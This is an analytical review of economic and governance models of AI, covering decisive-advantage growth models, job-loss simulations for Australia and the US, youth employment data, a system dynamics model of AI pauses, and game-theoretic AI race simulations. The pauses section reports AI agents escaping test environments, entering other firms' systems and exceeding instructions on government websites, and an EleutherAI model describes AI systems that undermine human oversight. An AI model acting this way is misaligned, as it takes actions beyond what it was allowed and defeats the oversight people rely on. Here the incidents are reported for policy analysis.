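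The main model assumes that AI labour can replace human labour perfectly in every task, whereas in GATE, tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back output. Sytsma also analyses a version in which AI is an imperfect substitute and finds that decisive advantage remains possible. In this version, extra AI adds less to output while human work is still important, which weakens the feedback loops that run through income. This effect fades once AI does most of the work, so whether a lead grows can depend on how far deployment has gone. The 4,000 runs do not include this version.

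The model also leaves out trade in goods and services, other countries, alliances and most political responses. These could strengthen or weaken the leader's dominance. For example, the leader's exports of AI services might make the follower richer and better equipped, or might discourage it from developing its own AI.

Finally, Sytsma assumes that AGI systems do what their operators want and that nobody misuses or loses control of them. In the equations, faster deployment can only help the leader. If hurried deployment caused serious accidents, the leader could lose part of its advantage, or both economies could suffer. The results apply only to a world that has avoided such failures.

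## Job loss and falling demand: a system dynamics model of Australia

If AI replaces workers, fewer people have wages to spend, so businesses may run short of customers. Such a shortage can't happen in RAND's model, where using more AI always raises income. Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues (2025) studied the possibility with a system dynamics model of Australia in *Generative AI may create a socioeconomic tipping point through labour displacement*. Their main concern is health, because insecure work and unemployment are known risk factors for mental illness and suicide. *Artificial intelligence, recessionary pressures and population health* adds that a country needs a strong economy to pay for health care.

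### From lost wages to lost customers

The argument starts with firms that buy AI and need less labour. Some people lose their jobs or get fewer hours, so household income falls and people buy less. Firms that sell less then cut output and hiring, which lowers income again in a reinforcing loop. New kinds of work counteract this loop, as do productivity gains that make goods cheaper.

A simple calculation, with invented numbers and not the study's equations, shows what decides the outcome. Suppose that displacement directly removes d per cent of household income, and that every further 1% fall in income costs another k per cent through lower spending and hiring. The losses add up to

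total fall in income = d + kd + k²d + … = d / (1 − k), if k is less than 1

If d is 10% and k is 0.5, income falls by 20% and then stops falling. If k is 1 or more, each round of losses is at least as large as the one before, and the slump continues until something outside the loop stops it.

Among the counterforces, new jobs reduce d. So does spending on data centres while construction lasts, because builders and equipment makers earn wages too. Lower prices leave income unchanged but let people buy more with it. If prices fall by 5%, a 20% loss of income reduces what people can buy by only 16%.

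Government transfers weaken every round of losses. If they replace 40% of lost income, the 20% fall in the example shrinks to 8.6%. Transfers can also stop a runaway slump. When k is 1.2, losses would keep growing without transfers, but replacing 40% of lost income limits the fall to about 21%. Whether a real economy enters such a slump therefore depends on policy as well as technology.

### The results for 2050

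Occhipinti and colleagues report that even a moderate increase in the ratio of AI capital to labour could double labour underutilisation by mid-2050. Underutilisation covers people who have no job and people who want more hours than they get. The published abstract gives these effects:

| Outcome by mid-2050 | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disposable income per person | −26% | −20.6% to −31.8% |
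| Consumption index | −21% | −13.6% to −28.3% |

Intervals like these usually show how much the results change when the modellers vary the inputs, and don't account for the chance that the equations are wrong. So although neither interval includes zero, they don't justify 95% confidence that Australian incomes will fall.

In these results, consumption falls less than income. If people spent the same share of their income as before, prices about 6% lower would account for the difference. Cheaper goods or lower saving make up only a small part of the lost income.

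To prevent the fall in income, the economy would have to create new jobs at at least 10.8 times the current rate. How difficult that would be depends on how low the current rate is and what it measures. American employers added an average of 86,000 jobs a month in the first ten months of 2026, up from 9,700 a month in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026). Net job creation rose almost ninefold in a year without any transformation of the labour market, because 2025 was so weak. If the Australian rate counts only jobs in new lines of work, or counts jobs created without subtracting those lost, an elevenfold increase would be much harder to achieve.

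### What "tipping point" means

The study's tipping point is a level of the AI-capital-to-labour ratio beyond which even high rates of job creation cannot prevent a fall in consumption. Occhipinti and colleagues say its exact level will vary between economies, and claim only to have shown that such a threshold is possible.

This is a weaker result than a self-sustaining slump. A threshold of this kind could arise just from AI displacing workers who then spend less. Consumption would fall whenever workers lost jobs faster than new ones appeared, even if firms never responded to weaker sales. For a slump to sustain itself, lower spending must also reduce hiring by enough to keep k at 1 or above. The reported falls in income and consumption do not show how strong that effect is.

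The threshold also depends on what rate of job creation the modeller counts as "high", because a high enough rate could offset any amount of displacement. The history of earlier technologies is only a rough guide to how fast an economy can create new kinds of work.

In their abstract, Occhipinti and colleagues present government action as the remedy for a downturn. They do not report there how the threshold changes when transfers replace lost wages or when investment in AI creates jobs. Both would make the threshold harder to reach, as the simple calculation shows, so the headline figures are best read as results for an economy in which these two effects stay weak.

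The ratio is an ambiguous warning signal, because a government that watched only the ratio could not tell displacement from an investment boom. It rises by 5% if firms install 5% more capital and keep all their workers, which may be a boom with full employment. It also rises by 5% if capital stays the same and firms cut labour by 4.8%, which is the displacement described in the study.

### An American model in which falling demand slows automation

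Moosavihaghighi's 2025 conference paper, *System Dynamics Analysis of AI's Socioeconomic Impact*, applies the same method to the United States. Its model simulates 2000 to 2035 with six reinforcing and five balancing loops. In one reinforcing loop, automation raises unemployment and holds down wages, company owners grow richer, and they invest the gains in more AI. In another, inequality keeps poorer people out of training, which leaves them unemployed and widens inequality further.

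In Moosavihaghighi's model, unemployment cuts consumer spending, so firms earn less and invest less in AI, which slows automation. Lost demand is therefore a balancing loop, whereas in the Australian argument it makes the slump worse. Both can be true, because a firm with falling sales may cancel AI projects, lay off staff or do both. It may also buy more AI to save on wages, which would turn the balancing loop into a reinforcing one. Evidence on what firms cut first in a downturn would help to decide between the two models.

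The table gives the results for 2035. The Gini coefficient measures income inequality from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all of it), and in the paper's data it was 0.447 in 2024. DeepSeek is a low-cost Chinese AI model.

| Scenario | AI investment | Unemployment | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | $152 billion | 5.2% | 0.49 |
| American firms race against DeepSeek | over $200 billion | 6.5% | 0.52 |
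| American firms adopt DeepSeek | $140 billion | 4.8% | 0.46 |
| AI tax, retraining and slower automation | $152 billion | 4.5% | 0.44 |
| Wider package with hiring quotas and payments to displaced workers | $152 billion | 4.3% | 0.42 |

The policy results follow closely from the numbers that represent each policy. In the retraining scenario, for example, Moosavihaghighi lowers the sensitivity of jobs to automation from 0.018 to 0.012 and raises the rate of redistribution from 0.020 to 0.035. Unemployment and inequality then fall. The run shows what would happen in the model if retraining protected a third of the threatened jobs, but it is not evidence that retraining would protect that many.

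The paper also reports some of its results inconsistently. The Gini coefficient under the wider package is 0.37 in one table but 0.42 in the conclusion. The paper says the retraining scenario cuts the growth of AI investment from about 40% to about 10% over the decade, but the summary lists the same $152 billion with and without the policy.

Moosavihaghighi reports that the model matches history very closely, with an average error of only 2.8% for unemployment. This is puzzling, because American unemployment rose sharply after the 2008 financial crisis and again in the 2020 pandemic, and none of the model's eleven feedback loops represents banking or epidemics. The close fit probably comes more from inputs tuned to the data than from the AI mechanisms that drive the forecast.

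AI investment already appears to be growing faster than the model assumes. American data-centre construction reached an annual pace of $105.2 billion in October 2026, nearly double that of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times. The model's figure for all AI investment in 2024 was about $104 billion. The two measures cover different things, but construction alone was more than two-thirds of the model's projection for total AI investment in 2035.

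### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign of displacement in 2026 comes from the payroll records of several million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025.

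Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay hardly changed. The declines occurred mainly where people use AI to take over tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it to assist their work. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused these facts. The gap shrinks when they control for the education an occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. Their sample includes only firms that existed throughout the period, and it overrepresents large firms.

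The economist David Deming suspects that remote work, rather than AI, is behind the fall in junior hiring. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), he points out that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT appeared. OPB also describes a New York Fed analysis, which found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young workers' unemployment.

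The timing is a good argument that AI did not cause the first decline, but a less convincing argument that it did not cause the later one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposed occupations were back to about their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and then fell below it, and that the gap remains after accounting for remote work. The early drop may have been a correction after the pandemic, and AI may have contributed to the later one.

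The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* raises a different doubt by reporting that unemployment has risen over three years for young people without degrees as well as for graduates, although those without degrees are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. A generally weak market for young workers would explain both increases, but not why young people's employment shrank in exposed occupations while it grew in others.

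Research from elsewhere is mixed too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and total employment, and a British study that found that firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, especially of juniors. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, dates similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain to 2022, which leaves the question of timing open.

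### Low unemployment and a later threshold

The wider American labour market showed no slump in late 2026. Unemployment stayed between 4.1% and 4.3% from March to October (The Tribune, *US nonfarm payrolls rise by 165,000 in October*, 2026). It fell to 4.0% in November, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month (RTTNews, *U.S. Employment Unexpectedly Edges Modestly Lower In November*, 2026).

Unemployment can stay low when few jobs are being created, because retirements and tighter immigration rules have reduced the number of people looking for work. The unemployment rate also excludes part-time workers who want more hours. In October, 7.1 million Americans were unemployed and another 4.8 million worked part-time because they could not get full-time work, together about 7% of the labour force. A doubling like the one in the Australian model would raise that share to about 14%.

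Meanwhile, investment was creating jobs. Factories added 101,000 jobs and construction firms 95,000 in the first ten months of 2026, after both had cut jobs in 2025, and The Straits Times attributes part of the recovery to the AI boom. Employment can therefore grow for a time even as the ratio of AI capital to labour rises. But these jobs depend on continued building, so they could disappear just as AI in the finished data centres begins to replace other workers.

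This evidence does not rule out a threshold that an economy might cross decades later, just as years of growth could not test World3's collapse. The gap among young workers supports at most the model's first step, that AI reduces jobs in some occupations. People aged 22 to 25 earn too small a share of national income for their losses alone to depress demand.

The later links can be tested before any national slump. Some cities depend far more than others on exposed occupations. If the argument is right, spending in those cities should weaken after hiring does, and jobs that AI cannot do, such as restaurant work and hairdressing, should then decline. The size of this second decline in jobs, relative to the first, would give an estimate of k.

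## Incidents, regulation and pauses: a system dynamics model of AI governance

*Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, by Petillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, includes regulation in a feedback loop. AI causes harm, harm makes people angry, and their anger leads to rules that slow AI down. In the models described earlier, governments act only when a modeller changes the settings. The team built the model at AI Safety Camp, a three-month online research programme, and posted it on the forum LessWrong in June 2026. According to the programme's announcement, *AI Safety Camp 11*, the project aimed to help the campaign group PauseAI and its allies by mapping routes to an international treaty that would pause AI development, but the model would not assume such a treaty was the best option.

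### Three layers and four groups of loops

The model's bottom layer, "reality", contains the technology and the market forces that drive AI development. The middle layer, "perception", contains the harms AI causes now and those it may cause later. Industry lobbying, activism and public concern shape national and international regulation in the top layer, "response", and this regulation limits growth in the bottom layer.

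Petillo and colleagues sort the main loops into four groups. In the first, each advance in AI capabilities leads to further advances by providing better tools and attracting investment. In the second, more capable AI gives safety researchers better tools and more advanced systems to study. But the systems they need to control also become more powerful, so better safety research does not guarantee better control.

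The third group is the balancing loop that could lead to a pause. As capabilities grow, present harms and the risk of losing control increase, public grievance rises, and governments respond with limits on AI. Loops in the fourth group speed up or obstruct that response. Activists push for regulation, and companies with a stake in AI resist it. The more the economy depends on AI, the more money there is for lobbying against a pause, which allows AI to keep growing. Companies' voluntary promises can strengthen this loop by making binding rules seem unnecessary.

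To simplify the mathematics, the modellers put everything on a scale from 0 to 1. For capabilities, 1 means "full AGI", the point at which many of the model's assumptions break down. The common scale makes it easy to combine quantities that have no natural unit, but nobody could check whether a value such as 0.6 for public grievance is correct.

The model also treats everything as changing smoothly. Real grievance often follows headline events that come at unpredictable times, but the model replaces these events with an "incident rate", roughly the expected amount of harm. This simplification can change the outcome if politicians react only to big shocks. Suppose they pass a law when grievance reaches 0.6, and grievance fades within a year. Incidents that add 0.2 every year never lead to a law, but a single incident every four years that adds 0.8 does, even though the average is the same.

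### From harm to regulation

People have to learn about an incident, become aggrieved and put pressure on politicians, who then have to act. Petillo and colleagues expect loss and delay at every step. Researchers may feel too defeated to raise the alarm, and employees who report a problem may have little legal protection. Companies may persuade people that "AI safety" is about minor problems.

Because AI develops quickly, the modellers place great value on anything that skips or shortens a step. They suggest that even transparency bills that may look weak, such as the AI Risk Evaluation Act, could be important if they help governments respond sooner to incidents. Chatham House (2026), which did not use a simulation, similarly recommends that governments act before a crisis to give AI safety institutes formal crisis powers and define what would trigger them.

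A step can also amplify the signal. The public might react to what an incident implies about the future as well as to the harm it did, or might overreact. Politicians might do more than voters demand. Petillo and colleagues consider such amplification even more important than reducing losses and delays.

### How fast a limit must grow

A smaller model that Petillo and colleagues built shows when a limit can stop a process that feeds on itself. They describe its behaviour in words and graphs. The equations below are a reconstruction that reproduces this behaviour, and may differ from the ones they used. C is capacity, such as AI capability, and L is the limiter, such as regulation, measured in the same units:

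dC/dt = a(C − L)

dL/dt = k(C − L)

Here a is the rate at which capacity accelerates, and k is the rate at which the gap between capacity and limiter turns into new limits. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

d(C − L)/dt = (a − k)(C − L)

If k is below a, the gap grows exponentially, and so does capacity. If they are equal, the gap stays constant and capacity grows in a straight line. If k is above a, the gap closes and capacity levels off.

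Suppose capacity starts at 1, the limiter starts at 0, and a is 0.5 per year. Without the limiter, capacity would reach 148 after ten years. The table shows the results for three values of k.

| k | Gap after 10 years | Capacity after 5 years | Capacity after 10 years | Later growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12.2 | 6.0 | 23.4 | Exponential |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 0.5 a year |
| 1 | 0.007 | 1.9 | 2.0 | Levels off at 2 |

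Signal losses along the path to regulation reduce k. If k would be 1 without losses, but each of four steps passes on only 80% of the signal, k falls to 0.41 and capacity grows exponentially. If the public's reaction instead amplifies the signal by 50% at one of those steps, k rises to 0.77 and capacity levels off at about 2.9.

Petillo and colleagues conclude that only the ratio of k to a determines the shape of the curve, while the starting capacity and the absolute speed merely stretch the graph. That is true of the reconstruction as well, but the height of the graph matters if some level of capability is dangerous. When the limiter starts at zero, capacity levels off at

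starting capacity × k / (k − a)

If a capacity of 1 stands for AGI and capacity starts at 0.3, its final level stays below 1 only if k is more than 1.43 times a. If capacity has already reached 0.8 when the limiter starts to grow, k must be more than five times a.

The rule about the ratio also fails once there is a lasting delay. If regulators respond to the gap as it was some time ago, with a at 0.5 and k at 1, the gap still closes when the delay is shorter than about 1.2 years. With a longer delay, capacity and limiter overshoot each other in ever larger swings, although the ratio is unchanged. These swings are unrealistic, because they require AI capabilities to shrink whenever the limiter is ahead. But they show that the simple rule can't be applied to the full model, where delay is a central concern.

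### What modellers learn from building the model

A common criticism of system dynamics is that putting precise numbers on poorly understood ideas makes them look settled. Petillo and colleagues reply that being specific is different from being confident. When they had to make unexamined assumptions precise enough to calculate with, they became uncomfortable with them, and their list of known unknowns grew. They see the diagram as the main product and use the output mostly as a consistency check. They have not yet done a sensitivity analysis, which would vary the inputs across reasonable ranges to see whether the results hold, and they cite a lack of time and suitable tools.

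This defence is convincing when applied to the people who build a model. The team began with plain-English stories about cause and effect. Some members looked for research that supported or challenged the stories, while others drew them as maps and later turned the maps into equations. When they had difficulty doing this, they had usually found a gap in their understanding. But they also gave the model adjustable settings, meant mainly for activists and policymakers. Someone who only changes those settings and looks at the graph misses most of what the team learned by building the model, and may well take the numbers as settled.

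The team's use of the output is harder to defend. When a run produced an implausible outcome, they reconsidered the logic behind it. This catches mistakes, but it also builds the modellers' expectations into the model. For example, if an early version showed regulation stopping AI growth within a year, modellers who found this implausible might add losses and delays until it no longer happened. The finished model would then seem to show that losses and delays hold regulation back.

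Implausible results can be the most informative, as when World3 still collapsed with doubled resources and GATE produced extreme growth figures. The pause model would be easier to judge if its builders published the versions they rejected and explained why. A second team that expects governments to overreact to AI could also build its own version.

The Takshashila Institution's *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* (2026) maps the problem differently, in a causal loop diagram (a map of causes without equations) centred on "creative insecurity". The term, from Mark Taylor's book *The Politics of Innovation*, describes how outside threats make rival groups within a country unite to fund technology. In the diagram, insecurity leads to industrial policy, which brings in investment and raises capability. Petillo and colleagues also include strategic competition, but mainly as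 a story that crowds out safety in political debate. If insecurity drives the whole system, responding faster to incidents may achieve little until relations between rival countries improve. The two diagrams make the disagreement clear, but settling it would require evidence about how governments behave.

EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* also relies on uncertain numbers, but it tests its model more thoroughly than this one was tested. It divides the AI systems that help build their successors into those that cooperate with human oversight and those that undermine it. The modellers use Monte Carlo sampling to cover a range for each uncertain input. With the central values, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%, well above the 10% they treat as high risk. That share falls to just under 10% if cooperative AI accidentally produces uncooperative AI at half the assumed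 rate, or if finding and fixing misbehaviour is three to six times as effective as assumed. The modellers also predicted that newer audits would find more misbehaviour in the same AI system, and found support for this in Anthropic's published evaluations. The ranges still rest partly on judgement, but critics can see which numbers to dispute.

### The pauses of 2026

Within weeks of the pause model's publication, a series of real incidents tested the path from harm to regulation. In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on several models with reduced safeguards when the models exploited weaknesses in its infrastructure, reached the internet and entered the systems of other organisations, including the AI start-up Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training on 20 July,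 after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The incident was one reason, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* also points to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI was therefore responding to possible future harm as well as harm already done.

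OpenAI's second pause, in September, probably began before the public knew of either problem reported as its trigger. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at about 20 September, before the disclosure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives a different trigger, a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

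In both cases, the company slowed down in direct response to an incident, without waiting for public grievance to produce a law. None of the four groups of loops includes this direct link. The pause model includes voluntary commitments, but treats them as weakening the case for binding rules. To represent the pauses, it would need a fast balancing loop inside the reality layer, and perhaps a link through which a pause calms the public and so reduces pressure for regulation.

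Short pauses alone have little effect on the growth curve. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days combined. In the reconstruction without a limiter, stopping all progress for that long would leave capacity only about 3% lower at any later date than it would otherwise have been, and growth would resume at the same rate as before. Some research also continued during the real pauses.

The pauses may have mattered more for safety. During the September pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training. This is an example of the second group of loops, in which capable AI helps safety research. According to The Straits Times, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research, who had found other weaknesses in a pilot review, said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for those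 weaknesses.

On the political path, awareness sometimes came late. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists a May incident in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test. Google disclosed it only on 18 September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. A rule requiring prompt reports could have prevented most of the four-month delay. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role about a week after the start-up detected the intrusion, but no comparable government action followed quickly. Lawmakers pressed AI companies to slow down, but Condon reports that President Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" because the United States was ahead of China.

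That response fits Petillo and colleagues' expectation that much of the signal gets lost in politics. It fits the Takshashila Institution's diagram at least as well, since Trump's reason was competition with a rival country. Neither group predicted how much regulation would follow an incident, or how soon, so these events can't show that either diagram is wrong.

No safety incident caused Anthropic's later delay, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei (UNN, *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, 2026). On 30 November, he announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to build its successors. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. To represent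 such a decision, the pause model would need companies that weigh expected risks against commercial pressure, even without an incident.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei considers voluntary measures insufficient and wants federal law to require risk assessments and outside testing. A company that slows down has a commercial reason to want the same rules for its rivals, so a voluntary pause can increase industry support for regulation, but it could also reduce public demand for regulation. Surveys before and after a pause would help show which effect is stronger.

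## Competing developers: evolutionary simulations of an AI race

A company that slows down to make its AI safer may lose to a rival that doesn't. Evolutionary game theory studies such conflicts by simulating a population of players who tend to copy whoever earns more. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) used it in *To regulate or not* to work out when developers racing to dominate a field of AI would ignore safety, and when regulation would help.

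### The rules of the race

In each round, two teams choose between safe and unsafe development. A safe team pays a cost, c, and advances one step. An unsafe team pays nothing and advances s steps, where s is greater than 1. The teams also share a market worth b per round in proportion to their speeds. The first team to complete W steps wins a prize, B, and teams that finish together split it.

Unsafe development carries two risks. The first is a setback that destroys everything the team has earned, which has probability p if the team ignores safety in every round and p/2 if it does so in half the rounds. The second is that outsiders discover the unsafe work and refuse the team's products, so the team earns nothing that round. Han and colleagues usually set c at 1, b at 4, B at 10,000 and s at 1.5.

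A player can be always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe. Conditionally safe players act safely in the first round and then copy their rival's previous move.

The population has 100 players, all equally likely to race one another. From time to time, one player compares its average earnings with another's and copies that player's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (other's earnings − own earnings)))

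β sets how much success matters. If β is 0.1, a player copies someone who earns 10 more 73% of the time, and someone who earns 10 less 27% of the time. Very occasionally, a player tries a strategy at random. Han and colleagues then calculate how much time the population spends on each strategy in the long run.

### When a short race creates a dilemma

If a race takes 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 for each step, so market income of at most 4 a round hardly matters. Two safe teams finish together and average 50 a round each. Two unsafe teams finish 1.5 times as fast and would average 75, but a setback wipes this out with probability p. An unsafe team that races a safe one takes the whole prize. In units of B/W, a team's expected earnings per round are:

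| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe team | s(1 − p) | s(1 − p)/2 |

A population in which everyone is safe earns more than one in which everyone is unsafe if 1/2 is greater than s(1 − p)/2, which means

p > 1 − 1/s

Whether safe play spreads is a different matter, because a strategy has to do well against both kinds of rival while the population is mixed. In a large population, a lone safe player is more likely to convert an unsafe population than the reverse if the top row of the table adds up to more than the bottom row:

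1/2 > s(1 − p) + s(1 − p)/2, or p > 1 − 1/(3s)

When s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, teams would earn more if all were safe, but imitation leads them to cut corners. At p = 0.6, for example, two safe teams earn 50 each. A team that cuts corners against a safe rival earns 60, so others copy it, and once all teams cut corners, each earns only 30.

Conditional safety doesn't help in a short race. A conditionally safe team falls half a step behind an unsafe rival in the first round and never catches up, so it loses the prize.

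Adding teams makes the dilemma worse, because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones. For N teams, the 3 in the second threshold becomes N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N), and the first threshold stays the same.

| Speed advantage, s | Unsafe play is better for the group below | Safe play spreads above (two teams) | Safe play spreads above (five teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
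| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

### Why regulation can do harm in the model

Han and colleagues recommend safety rules only inside the dilemma range. Above it, safe play spreads anyway, so a rule changes nothing. Below it, a rule lowers the players' payoffs. When p is 0.1, for example, two unsafe teams have an expected payoff of 67.5 each, and forcing them to be safe would cut that to 50.

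This advice depends on whose welfare is counted. The model defines "social welfare" as the developers' average payoff, which excludes harm to anyone else. If every setback harmed outsiders as much as it harmed the team, then with s at 1.5, unsafe play would be better overall only if p were below 0.17, not 0.33. If outsiders lost ten times as much as the team, the limit would be 0.03.

Han and colleagues tested a version in which an unsafe team's setback also destroys its safe rival's earnings, and the short-race thresholds stayed the same. This offers limited reassurance, because a safe team that races an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has almost no earnings left to lose.

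The lower threshold also depends on the model scoring teams by their earnings per round, which makes a prize that arrives in two-thirds of the time count 1.5 times as much. If teams cared only about the size of the prize, any risk would make two unsafe teams worse off than two safe ones, because they would split the same prize and sometimes lose it. Safe play would then always be better for the group, but it would spread only if p were above 0.67. The case against regulating low-risk races therefore holds only if reaching the prize sooner is valuable in itself.

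### Long races

If the race takes a million steps, the prize adds only 0.01 per round, so the outcome depends mainly on market income. Two safe teams each earn 1 per round, which is half the market minus the cost of safety. Without monitoring, two unsafe teams each earn an expected 2(1 − p), so developers do better by playing unsafe when p is below 0.5.

But conditionally safe play spreads whenever p is above 0.25, because conditionally safe players do well against one another and an unsafe rival can exploit them for only one round. Between 0.25 and 0.5, players settle on safety although they would earn more without it. Monitoring can widen this range. If outsiders discover unsafe work half the time, always-safe play spreads at any level of risk, even though unsafe play is still better for the developers when p is below 0.33. Han and colleagues conclude that governments may need to encourage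 risk-taking in long races.

This result depends on a questionable payoff formula, which spares conditionally safe players from setbacks even when they copy an unsafe rival for almost the entire race. If they ran the same risk as that rival, conditional safety would spread only above 0.5, the point at which it becomes better for the group, and the conflict without monitoring would disappear. The advice to encourage risk also rests on counting money saved on safety as a pure gain, again with no cost to the public.

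### Developers with unequal connections

Real companies don't all compete with one another on equal terms. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places up to about 1,000 developers on networks where each one races against and copies only its neighbours. The model keeps only the always-safe and always-unsafe strategies.

The results hardly changed on square grids, where everyone has the same number of neighbours. Unsafe play became much less common in short races on scale-free networks, which have a few highly connected hubs. It fell further if a developer's rivals also tended to compete with one another, but the dilemma did not disappear.

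The payoffs suggest why hubs matter. A developer's score is the sum of its earnings from all its races, so a hub usually outscores its neighbours and they copy it. At a p of 0.6, an unsafe hub earns 60 from each safe neighbour at first, but only 30 once that neighbour has copied it. A safe hub earns 50 from each neighbour that has copied it. Hubs therefore do better in the long run by being safe, and the rest of the network copies them.

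Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some developers permanently safe, starting with those that had the most links. In short races with a p of 0.5, converting the hubs sharply reduced unsafe play throughout the network, and converting less connected developers added little. In long races, converting only the largest hub, one developer in a thousand, was enough to make the whole population safe in most runs, even where the developers would have earned more from unsafe play.

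However, unequal connections did not always favour safety. Without outside intervention, hubs in long races preferred unsafe development, and the networks sometimes produced more unsafe development than a fully mixed population did, even where safety was better for the group.

The effect also almost vanished when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's score by its number of links. It therefore depends on whether a company with forty rivals can win forty prizes, which is plausible if it competes in forty separate markets, but not if all of them are racing for the same general-purpose AI. There are also too few frontier companies to form a scale-free network. Persuading a well-connected company to be safe may still influence others, but the simulation can't be used to estimate how much, partly because its permanently safe developers never go bankrupt or lose their investors.

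### People playing the race

Researchers have had both language models and people play such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them.

Each round used the payoffs from Han's game without monitoring, and unsafe development was again 1.5 times as fast as safe development. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money. A winner who had always played unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group, and a winner who had played unsafe half the time had half that chance. Participants could see their rival's last move and position.

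Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People played unsafe as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. Unsafe play was more common in the 10% group, which the researchers added after seeing the first results. (One caption in the paper reverses this difference, but the statistics and the rest of the text do not.)

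The first failure is a problem for the theory because risks of 60% and 90% lie on opposite sides of the threshold above which safe play should spread. The researchers' own model of the experiment also predicts a switch to conditionally safe play at 90%. However, each person played only one short race and could not copy more successful players, whereas the thresholds describe a population after much copying. The experiment therefore shows how people react within a race but does not test the imitation rule.

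People did react to their rival. In one version of the main analysis, the odds that someone would play unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, which would raise a 50% chance to 70%. Part of this probably reflects differences between pairs, since two reckless people who meet will both keep playing unsafe. In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for such differences, the odds were 1.3 times as high for people who had just played safe themselves, a result that narrowly misses statistical significance. The equivalent figure in the main analysis was 1.9.

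The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed version of the main analysis, being one step further behind raised the odds of unsafe play by about a third, but only if both players had just played safe. If the participant had just played unsafe, the estimated effect reversed, with leaders more likely to play unsafe again. When the analysis didn't separate cases by the players' previous moves, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play.

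Falling behind could still affect how people play without showing up in these data. People get ahead by playing unsafe, so the leaders include many who would have played unsafe in any position. Giving a random player in each pair a head start would separate the effect of position from players' existing tendencies.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model that adds a fourth strategy, which starts unsafe and then copies the rival. The model reproduces the difference between the low-risk group and the other two. But the best fit has a β of only 0.01, which means a player would have a 52% chance of copying someone who earned 10 more, compared with 50% if earnings made no difference. The data therefore offer little support for the idea that successful strategies spread.

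### The number of firms and their resources

In Han's game, an unsafe team can lose no more than its earnings. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a disaster that ruins everyone, whichever firm causes it. The paper solves for an equilibrium instead of simulating imitation. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely if it gets there first.

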